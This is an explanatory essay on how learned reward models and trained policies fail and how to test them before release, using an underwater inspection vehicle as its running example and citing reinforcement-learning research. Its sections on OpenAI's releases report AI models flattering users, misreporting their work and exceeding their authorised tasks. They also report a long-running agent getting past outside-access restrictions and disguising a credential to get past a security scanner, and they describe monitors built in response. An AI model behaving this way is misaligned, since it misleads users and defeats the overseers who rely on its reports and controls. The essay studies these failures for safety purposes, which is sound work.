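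In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes a reward model fail when new agents are trained on it. In one task, using a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent practised between batches, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each.

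The original agents improved with more practice, while the new agents got worse. Someone who tested only the original agents would therefore have ranked the reward models in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of clips is the cause. Original agents trained for 8 million steps soon ran well, so most of their clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered good and bad running more evenly. A reward model fitted mostly to good running may guide an untrained agent poorly. This is still a hypothesis, and they didn't see a significant effect of this kind in their small grid worlds.

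One of those grid worlds consists of two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents seldom left it, so the data contained little about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes assigned a very high reward to a place there. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The networks overestimated the reward in different places, so averaging reduced these errors. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the difference.

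These tasks are simple, and a program gave all the answers. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helped here may not help at a larger scale.

A failed relearning test may not need to stop the vehicle's release, because the new agents will never go to sea. McKinney and colleagues accept that the original policy may be good enough if it only has to work in the exact environment where it trained. But the vehicle will meet conditions outside the simulator, and its owner will probably want to retrain it when it gets new thrusters. After a failure, the owner shouldn't reuse the reward model or cite high predicted reward as evidence that the policy is good. The policy should then be released only if it passes on human judgements, logs and trials alone.

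The owner can run the test on the vehicle without a true reward. The inspectors compare 40 clips from each new agent with 40 from the original policy, without knowing which is which. If a new agent earns high predicted reward but loses most of the comparisons, it has found an exploit in the reward model, and the inspectors can use its clips to decide what to label next. If its predicted reward stays low, the reward model may be poorly suited to training an agent from scratch, or the learning algorithm may have failed.

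Each new agent takes 40 hours of computing. Testing one isn't enough, because results can vary widely between agents trained on the same reward model. If one agent in five would fail, testing five gives a 67% chance of seeing at least one failure, and testing ten gives 89%.

### Judging whole dives

The inspectors have trained the vehicle on ten-second clips, but the customer will receive a 12-hour inspection. A vehicle could do well in nearly every clip and still photograph the same kilometre twice, skip the last weld or run out of power. Only a complete run shows these faults, so people need to judge complete runs before release.

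Watching at normal speed would take too long. A program can play uneventful stretches quickly and slow down at welds, cracks and near contact, which might reduce a dive to 90 minutes. Ten dives would then take 15 hours. The viewers need the outside view and the contact record as well as the camera picture. At least one of them should be an inspector whose answers didn't train the reward model, because the model may have learned the original two inspectors' blind spots.

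Ten dives say little about rare disasters. The simulator can run many more and check the logs for a lost vehicle or a hard collision. If none occurs, the number of dives determines how high the true failure rate could still plausibly be:

| Simulated dives without a failure | Failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 24 hours |
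| 300 | 1% | 72 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 240 hours |

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of losing the vehicle at least once in 100 dives is 63%, so the owner may well want more than 300 clean dives. These figures apply only to dives like the simulated ones. A thousand clean dives in still water provide almost no evidence about dives in a strong current.

### Changing the conditions

Trials in altered conditions look for behaviour that worked only because of some regular feature of the training. The most useful changes separate things that always occurred together:

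| Change in the simulator | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Cracks on clean pipe, and rust without cracks | The vehicle looks for rust instead of cracks |
| Seabed washed away under the pipe | It tries to pass through a gap that no inspector has judged |
| Stronger current, or one thruster at half power | Its thruster settings work only in the original simulator |
| Battery at 70% at the start | It turns back after a fixed time instead of watching the charge |
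| Lamp fails halfway | It keeps following a pipe that it can no longer photograph |

These trials can also expose goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

The owner should first change one condition at a time, so that a failure has an obvious cause, and then try random combinations. Ten conditions with five settings each have almost ten million combinations, so most will remain untested. The owner must base the pass mark on the logs and on people's judgements, because the reward model is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

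Developers of language models face the same limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests as proxies, since nobody can put a model in every possible environment. Language models may also recognise a test and act differently in it. In one study, models that often did this were, surprisingly, more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each one would misbehave.

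The vehicle's policy can depend on details that exist only in the simulator, such as perfectly even lamplight, even though it can't reason about whether it is in a test. Cabled runs in real water are the only check for this dependence before release. They should include a full 12-hour run on battery power, with the cable carrying only pictures and an emergency stop signal.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

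In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that had passed most of its tests, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

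The model had generally done well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the good results over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

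The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault because they partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI looks at user ratings, among other results, in such tests, so a model that has learned to win users' approval should do well in them. The vehicle's owner would make the same mistake by letting only the original two inspectors judge the final dives.

The update reached all users on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the measured results look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add a trial phase with volunteers. OpenAI could correct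 its mistake because millions of people were using the model in plain view, whereas the vehicle will operate with nobody watching it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It had also become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but OpenAI shelved it despite this improvement. The published accounts don't reveal what part learned rewards played in the failures, so the case is more useful as an example of a release decision than as evidence about the training method.

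OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The successor was worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own finding that it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

### A release checklist for the vehicle

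The owner should write down the pass marks before the tests begin, because seeing the results may tempt them to lower the marks. A good result on one line can't make up for a failure on another. If the vehicle fails and the owner retrains it, the next round needs new scenes, since the retrained vehicle may have learned the old ones. The numbers are illustrative.

| Test | Pass mark | If it fails |
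|---|---|---|
| 300 new comparisons, 100 each for bare pipe, welds and cracks, and silt and near contact | The reward model predicts at least 80% of each group | Collect more labels for the weak group, refit and resume training |
| Predicted reward against the simulator's log | It falls with every extra bump and rises with new pipe photographed | Check the reward model's inputs and the inspectors' instructions |
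| Five new agents trained on the frozen reward model | Each wins at least 14 of 40 comparisons with the original policy, and none bumps the pipe more often | Label the exploits, and don't reuse the reward model or count predicted reward as evidence |
| 1,000 simulated dives in ordinary conditions | No lost vehicle and no hard collision | Find the cause, retrain and start the count again |
| Ten whole dives, judged by the two inspectors and one outsider | All three would accept every inspection | Add longer clips or a rule for the fault, and retrain |
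| 500 simulated dives in altered conditions | The vehicle surfaces safely every time, even if it has to abandon the inspection | Train in the failed conditions, or forbid dives in them |
| 20 cabled runs in real water, one of them 12 hours long on battery power | The operator never needs the emergency stop | Correct the simulator and retrain |
| Written doubts from inspectors, pilot and engineers | A specific test has settled each one | Delay the release, even if every other result is good |
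| Comparison of the installed software with the tested version | They are identical | Install the tested version, or repeat the tests on the new one |

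## What is carried into deployment and how it fails

If the vehicle passes every test, the owner must decide which parts of the training software to install for the dive. The vehicle needs the policy, which chooses its actions. The owner can also install the reward model, so that the vehicle can score possible manoeuvres before picking one, or leave the learning algorithm running, so that the policy keeps changing. Either addition could help the vehicle adapt, but the vehicle would depend on a reward model that nobody can correct during the dive.

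### A fixed policy

A fixed policy is a network whose parameters no longer change. It needs little computing power, and the version that dives is the one the owner tested. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason to serve many users with a few policies instead of one each. American regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered medical exoskeletons, and a manufacturer would struggle to do all that for every user's personal policy. A policy that changed after every dive would create a similar problem.

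The reward model stays ashore, so its errors can do no further damage. But the vehicle also cannot tell when a familiar action now has a bad outcome. It responds to camera images as it learned to in training, so if a learned response doesn't suit a new situation, the vehicle will make much the same mistake each time it meets that situation.

### A policy that plans with the reward model

A planning vehicle tests its options in software before acting. Every few seconds, a program proposes perhaps 100 manoeuvres, and a world model predicts how the surroundings would respond to each one. The reward model scores the predictions, and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre with the highest score. The vehicle can therefore find a manoeuvre it never practised, and the owner can change its priorities by replacing the reward model without retraining the policy.

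The reward model needs the same inputs at sea as in training, including the contact signal and weld markers that only the simulator supplies. The owner must add a contact sensor and a program that recognises finished welds, or refit the reward model without these inputs and test it again.

Picking the highest of 100 scores is best-of-n sampling, so at every decision it favours manoeuvres that the reward model overrates. Errors in the world model make this worse. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) describe agents that plan to pass through the walls of a maze because their world model wrongly predicts that they can. Ordinary comparisons may encourage this, since a person choosing the better of two imagined runs may pick the one that cuts through the wall and arrives sooner. *RENEW* instead has people judge which run is more physically realistic, and uses their answers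 to correct the world model.

### An agent that goes on learning

The third option is to let the learning algorithm keep adjusting the policy to increase predicted reward. The vehicle could then adapt to a worn thruster or to water murkier than any in the simulator. But nobody supplies labels during a dive, so the reward model is frozen. When the Atari agents' reward model was frozen, their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. Liang and colleagues point out that reward models in use often have to score behaviour unlike their training data, including an agent's failures while exploring. Exploration can also damage the vehicle.

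One dive provides 432,000 steps, about an eighth of a training round in the simulator, so it should change the policy only slightly. After nine dives the vehicle has had more than a full round of practice without an inspector, and after 167 it has had as much practice as in its whole training. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the policy fixed at sea and retraining it ashore after the inspectors have judged clips from the latest dive.

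### Three vehicles at a steel frame

Suppose at kilometre 23 the pipe runs through a frame of steel tubes that protects a valve. No simulated dive contained such a frame. A good human inspector would photograph it from outside, then resume following the pipe on the far side.

The vehicle with a fixed policy might circle the frame. The pipeline was the only long tube in view during training, so the policy may have learned to follow any tube. The vehicle would then follow each side of the frame in turn, keeping the correct distance and taking sharp pictures until its battery ran low. It would probably do this at every similar frame, which would make the fault easy to find in the recordings.

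The planning vehicle compares manoeuvres lasting five seconds, in which ordinary inspection earns about 1.5 points. Its reward model has learned that fine detail is good, and its world model has never had to predict a collision with a thin bar (illustrative numbers):

| Manoeuvre | World model's prediction | Predicted reward | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the frame from outside | Clear view, no contact | 1.5 | The same |
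| Follow the pipe under the lowest bar | The vehicle fits through | 1.6 | The hull catches on the bar |
| Push the camera between two bars | Fine detail fills the picture | 4.0 | The vehicle gets stuck |

It chooses the last one. At another frame, with different light or fewer bars, it might choose the first and pass safely, so its behaviour is harder to predict than the fixed policy's.

The learning vehicle at first behaves like the one with the fixed policy. But the crossed bars earn high predicted reward, so each update makes it stay at them a little longer. After ten dives it may linger at anything with crossed edges, such as a fishing net, and do worse on ordinary pipe than the version the owner tested.

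If the reward model scored frames correctly, the planning vehicle could avoid the circling and the learning vehicle could improve with each dive, but the fixed policy would still circle. The choice therefore depends on how much the owner trusts the reward model in situations where nobody has judged any behaviour. If new agents trained on the reward model failed the relearning test, the owner shouldn't send that model to sea, leaving only the fixed policy.

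### Finding out which part failed

The owner can't tell from the recording alone why a recovered vehicle spent two hours at a frame. The reward model may overrate frames, or the policy may have learned a goal other than the one rewarded in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these cases by how the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. The score is high if the agent is exploiting a badly specified reward and low if it has a misgeneralised goal.

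The owner can rebuild the frame in the simulator and use the reward model to score the two hours, which contain 72,000 steps. Ordinary inspection at 0.03 per step would have earned 2,160 points. If the time at the frame scores 5,000, the reward model is wrong there. If it scores 70, the reward model is right and the policy is at fault (illustrative numbers). With a fixed policy, a high score proves that the reward model has an error, but not that the error caused the circling, because the policy was never trained near a frame and so never received that score.

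### When the learned reward follows the wrong rule

A learned reward can match the true one throughout training while following a different rule. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found an example in a very simple task, where an agent moves around a grid and earns 1 point for reaching a goal block placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They trained a network to predict this reward from the pictures before and after each move. The network learned from the true reward, which should be easier than learning from comparisons, and its predictions matched that reward closely.

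Michaud and colleagues then calculated saliency maps, which measure how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. A correct rule would use the picture before the move to find the goal, but the network responded almost entirely to the picture after it. They guessed that the network gave 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. This rule works in training because an agent that reaches the only goal block covers it up. They confirmed the guess with hand-made pictures. The output was close to 1 when the goal block was removed, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when there were two goal blocks, although the agent was standing on one of them.

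Such a reward could fail badly elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would draw the agent to this object, and the agent would earn nothing on the true reward. When they tested the network in a grid with two goals, however, its outputs were wrong but still higher at a goal than elsewhere, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

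Saliency maps can raise false alarms. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward network relied mainly on the score displayed on the screen. When the display was removed, the network's output became much noisier, but an agent trained on that output still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward.

The vehicle's reward model could have learned a similar rule, such as subtracting reward while an unphotographed weld is in view instead of adding reward when the weld is photographed. A planning vehicle could then press its camera against a steel plate, where no weld is visible. The owner can check for this by editing a weld out of a picture and seeing whether the predicted reward rises.

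### When the policy has learned another goal

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even with a perfect reward. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it using rewards built into games, so no labeller or reward model could have caused it. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. A program generated a wide variety of levels, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

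Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. But it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

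The algorithm had also trained a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic gave its highest estimates near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent passed through the wall, the estimate peaked just beforehand. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the same goal. The planning vehicle looks five seconds ahead, so it needs a similar estimate for the rest of the dive, and that estimate can be wrong even if the reward model is right.

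The substitute can be an object rather than a place. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

They suggest that this failure requires training varied enough to teach real skill, and another goal that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. The agent is more likely to learn the other goal if it is simpler or provides more frequent feedback. Following a tube is simpler than inspecting a pipeline, and it provides more frequent feedback because the vehicle can succeed at it ten times a second.

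It is hard to predict which substitute an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the others.

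Most of these agents had trained on one object and then a second, and they kept preferences from the first stage after the second. Swapping the order could change an agent's final preferences significantly. The vehicle begins by copying the pilot's harbour runs, so it may also keep some of the pilot's habits after later training. However, both stages in these experiments used rewards, not copying.

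Language models can fail in similar ways. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate, but the models learned to choose by position. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that reliably reached its goal in a grid still picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and in 67.3% when one of two paths had a key on it. The paper's conjecture is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training can compete with a goal stated in the instructions.

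### Which added data helps

More comparisons of familiar scenes can't settle what the vehicle should do at the frame. Suppose one reward function rewards pictures of the pipeline, and another rewards pictures of any steel tube. By Bayes' rule, the inspectors' answers change the odds between them as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{pipeline})}{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{any tube})}$$

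The pipeline is the only tube in the training scenes, so both functions predict every answer equally well and the fraction is always 1. The odds are therefore the same after 20,000 comparisons as after 2,000. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for the corresponding problem with an agent's goals, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it.

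A few comparisons with a frame in view can distinguish the two functions. The inspectors compare a pass along the pipe with an equally sharp pass along a tube of the frame. Suppose the pipeline function predicts a 90% chance that they prefer the pipe, and the any-tube function predicts 50%. Each answer for the pipe then multiplies the odds in favour of the pipeline function by 1.8, and each answer for the frame multiplies them by 0.2. If nine out of ten answers favour the pipe, even odds become about 40 to 1.

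These answers correct the reward model but not the policy. As long as the pipeline is the only tube in the simulator, a policy that follows any tube earns full reward, so training won't correct it. The vehicle also has to be trained near frames, with a reward model that scores them properly.

A little variation in training is sometimes enough, but the amount needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But an agent that had to find cheese near one corner of a maze kept relying on the cheese's location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

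A program can also search for the most useful scenes. Suppose 2% of simulated dives include a frame and the vehicle earns nothing on those dives. Its average reward falls by only 2%, so fixing the problem would do little for an algorithm that maximises the average. On a dive with a frame, however, the vehicle's regret is 100%, the worst possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when an algorithm approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst-case expected regret. In small grid worlds, methods that choose training levels by regret resisted the failure better than random variation did, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret. These methods also need a correct reward and a simulator that can produce the relevant scene.

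An agent might also learn from new scenes without any reward. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using an algorithm called ACE learned the intended goal by continuing to train, without reward information, on levels where the coin was in a different place.

A vehicle that plans with a world model may need new data for that model too. Bhamidipaty and colleagues corrected world models for small mazes using 1,600 comparisons answered by a program. In 10-by-10 mazes, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 93.2% when the imagined runs began in random places, and to 97.2% when they began mostly where the model was uncertain. Comparisons are better for correcting a world model than for training one from scratch, which took around a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded moves.

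### Long-running agents in 2026

A language-model agent's behaviour can change during a run even if its parameters are fixed, because its input includes what it has already read and done. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal during a run. *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues' evaluation of goal drift, found that all the tested agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt while under pressure to abandon their goal.

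Newer models resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise the profit of a simulated investment fund while messages urged them to consider the environment. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably. The team then gave other models the history of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted and had them take over. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version that required a change of goal partway through, only GPT-5.1 did so. Many of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell their existing shares.

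Menon and colleagues ran each experiment in the fund simulation ten times and found that the effect varied greatly between settings. Still, the result suggests a test for any agent that keeps a record of its own run. If the vehicle's policy has a memory of the dive so far, the owner should also start some simulations partway through a dive that has already gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is the most detailed public account of a long-running agent ignoring its instructions. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to an internal channel. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on a public site. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions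 on outside access, then followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them on course for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole run, because each step can look acceptable when the sequence doesn't, and it can pause the run and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. However, OpenAI was assessing its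 own model and gave no failure rates. The monitor also relies on a user who can respond, which the vehicle doesn't have.

The incidents don't show that learning from human preferences was the cause. Brown and Young note that developers typically train leading models in several stages, and only one of these uses human feedback. OpenAI doesn't say how much each kind of reward contributed to this model's behaviour. The model's training may have rewarded finished tasks too heavily, the model may have learned to complete tasks regardless of the consequences even though the reward was sound, or it may have lost track of the instruction.

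Making a model more obedient can make it less useful. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because it exceeded its instructions. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the difficulty of keeping a model within its task without making it lazy when the work gets hard. The vehicle's owner has the same difficulty at kilometre 23. A vehicle may never finish a pipeline if it surfaces whenever it meets something unfamiliar, but it may get stuck in the frame if it always presses on.

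## Acting when nobody can be asked

At the steel frame, the inspectors' answers fit more than one reward function, and nobody can tell the vehicle which one is right until it surfaces. The owner can prepare the vehicle beforehand to detect such ambiguity and act cautiously when it does, and can use the recordings afterwards to resolve it.

### Keeping several reward functions

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted in the training situations, instead of as a definition of the goal. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer forgets to penalise it. They assume that

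$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta G}$$

where G is the average true reward that a robot following the written reward would collect on the training map, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. One candidate for the true reward penalises lava heavily and another ignores it. Both give the same G, because the training map has no lava. The written reward is therefore no evidence for either over the other, and the robot should keep both.

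The new maps in the tests were 5% lava. A robot that optimised the written reward exactly as given could drive through it. A robot that kept many candidate rewards and planned for the worst of them reliably avoided lava in the simplest tests, and did about as well with raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first labelled all terrain as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as target. A program that labels everything the vehicle sees as pipe, weld or seabed would hide the frame in the same way, by giving it one of those labels.

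Human comparisons can replace the written reward as evidence. Each network in the vehicle's ensemble is then one reward function that fits the inspectors' answers. Suppose three of them score two routes past the frame (illustrative numbers):

| Route | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: between the bars, close to the valve | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| B: around the outside | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 |

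Route A has the higher average score across the three reward models, but route B has the better worst-case score. A vehicle that maximises the average behaves exactly as if it had a single reward model that was certainly correct. Maximising the average is the better choice if the three models are equally likely to be right and their scores are accurate. But a planner tends to pick unfamiliar behaviour that the models score too highly. Model 3's score of 1 may also understate the harm if the vehicle gets stuck and never returns.

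The vehicle can take the lowest score that any candidate reward gives to a whole route, or the lowest score at each step. Taking it at each step is more cautious, because a different candidate can supply the lowest score each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this more robust in a preliminary comparison. The per-step version needs only one candidate to penalise any given hazard, whereas the whole-route version needs a single candidate that penalises all of them.

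### Scores need a common zero

Comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, so if the routes take the same time, adding 5 to both of model 3's scores would fit the inspectors' answers equally well. Route A would then score 9, 8 and 6, and route B 5, 5 and 9. Route A would now have the higher worst-case score, although each model's ranking of the routes would be unchanged.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, handle this with a small penalty during fitting that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead measure reward relative to a reference, such as the starting position or typical behaviour in training. Typical behaviour worked best in their tests, but they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

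The vehicle can compare each route with backing away, which is what it would do if it gave up on the frame. Suppose the three models score backing away at 2, 2 and 3. Subtracting these from the scores for each route leaves 7, 6 and −2 for route A, and 3, 3 and 1 for route B. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores no longer matters, because it doesn't change these differences. Route B scores higher than backing away under every model, so the vehicle takes it. If a fishing net blocks route B, the vehicle backs away, because route A could be worse than backing away.

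### Too much caution and shared mistakes

Planning for the worst case has a cost, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge: a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. One badly fitted model can also veto a good route. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average and the worst case are the two ends of an adjustable rule:

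$$\text{cautious score} = -\kappa \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i/\kappa}\right)$$

Here r₁ to rₙ are the scores from n reward models, and a smaller κ means more caution. For the two routes, the rule gives:

| Route | Average (κ very large) | κ = 10 | κ = 5 | κ = 1 | Lowest (κ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1 |
| B | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4 |

The choice switches at a κ of about 5. Hahami and colleagues tie κ to the strength of the KL penalty, but the vehicle's planner has no such penalty, so the owner has to set κ by trial and error. The owner can do this by staging frames, nets and wrecks that were absent from training and looking for a value at which the vehicle neither gets stuck nor gives up on easy cases.

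Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average approximates this rule, but it can be too severe. With κ at 1, route A scores −3.5, lower than the score from any of the three models. A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. The paper's formula puts the typical error at 71% of the variance with five models and 100% with three. The work is purely theoretical. It explains how the rules are related but does not show how well they protect an agent.

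An adjustable rule doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several language tasks, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but often gave different scores to answers from a policy trained on one of them. Models that shared their initial training on general text tended to overrate the same answers. Ensembles therefore worked better when their members had separate initial training, though all the ensembles beat single models.

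Some errors remained even with the best ensembles. Policies trained to write factually accurate summaries made them too short, policies trained for overall quality made them too long, and all the reward models gave these summaries high scores. Taking the lowest score also worked less well than taking the average, or the average minus a measure of spread. This counts against always using the lowest score, though the evidence comes from summarization, where an error does much less harm than losing a vehicle.

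The vehicle's owner can make shared mistakes less likely by building the reward models on different image networks and giving them different inputs. But if no inspector has judged a vehicle between steel bars, all the models may still reward the fine detail there, so the vehicle also needs a warning that doesn't depend on their scores.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

One such warning is distance from the training data. A program converts the last few seconds of camera and sonar data into a list of numbers and finds the nearest training example. If that example is far away, the situation is unfamiliar, even if the reward models agree. But the program also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new colour of paint on the pipe. Combining this warning with disagreement between the reward models covers more cases than using either alone.

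Both signals can be computed alongside a fixed policy. The reward models then raise alarms but don't select manoeuvres, so the planner can't exploit their errors.

The evidence on such signals comes mostly from language models. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct, and a model is overconfident if fewer are. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on three collections of comparisons, and none was consistently best. Starting from a model already trained to score answers mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models tended to be more overconfident. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found that existing methods performed inconsistently across datasets.

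Training can make a model's confidence less reliable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained a language model by rewarding only correct answers. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model's confidence was less well calibrated than before this training. Adding a reward for accurate confidence improved calibration without reducing the number of correct answers.

Two papers from October 2026 report similar progress with other methods. *RL-ARC* (2026) improved the calibration of reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures, which are closer to the images a camera takes in murky water. Its method had lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of distortion. Both papers tested their own methods, and neither tested a robot that had to decide whether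 to continue. The vehicle's owner should therefore measure how well the alarms work on the vehicle itself.

### When to stop

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the owner scores skipping the frame at −5 points, abandoning the dive at −200, and losing the vehicle at −1,000 (illustrative numbers). Skipping is worthwhile once the chance of losing the vehicle at the frame exceeds 0.5%, but abandoning the dive is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the vehicle by continuing exceeds 20%. The vehicle should therefore skip an object on slight suspicion but need much stronger evidence before it goes home.

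The vehicle has no reliable estimate of these chances, so the owner has to set the alarm levels by experiment. If the program checks for unfamiliarity every ten seconds, it makes 4,320 checks in a dive. A level that 1% of ordinary checks exceed causes about 43 false alarms. The owner runs ordinary dives to count false alarms and dives with staged objects to count misses (illustrative numbers):

| Share of ordinary checks above the level | False alarms per dive | Staged objects detected | Response |
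|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 95% | Slow down and save a full recording |
| 0.1% | 4 | 85% | Keep away from the object and go round it |
| 0.002% | 0.1 | 50% | Abandon the inspection |

The staged objects must be different from those used to develop the alarm, or the detection rate will look too good. The alarm also has to sound early enough for the vehicle to stop. If the vehicle takes two metres to stop, an alarm one metre from the bars counts as a miss.

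Some conditions should also end the inspection regardless of the learned reward, such as water in the hull or only enough charge left for the return trip plus a reserve. The vehicle measures these directly, so a simple fixed rule is more dependable than a neural network.

### Why standing still may not be safe

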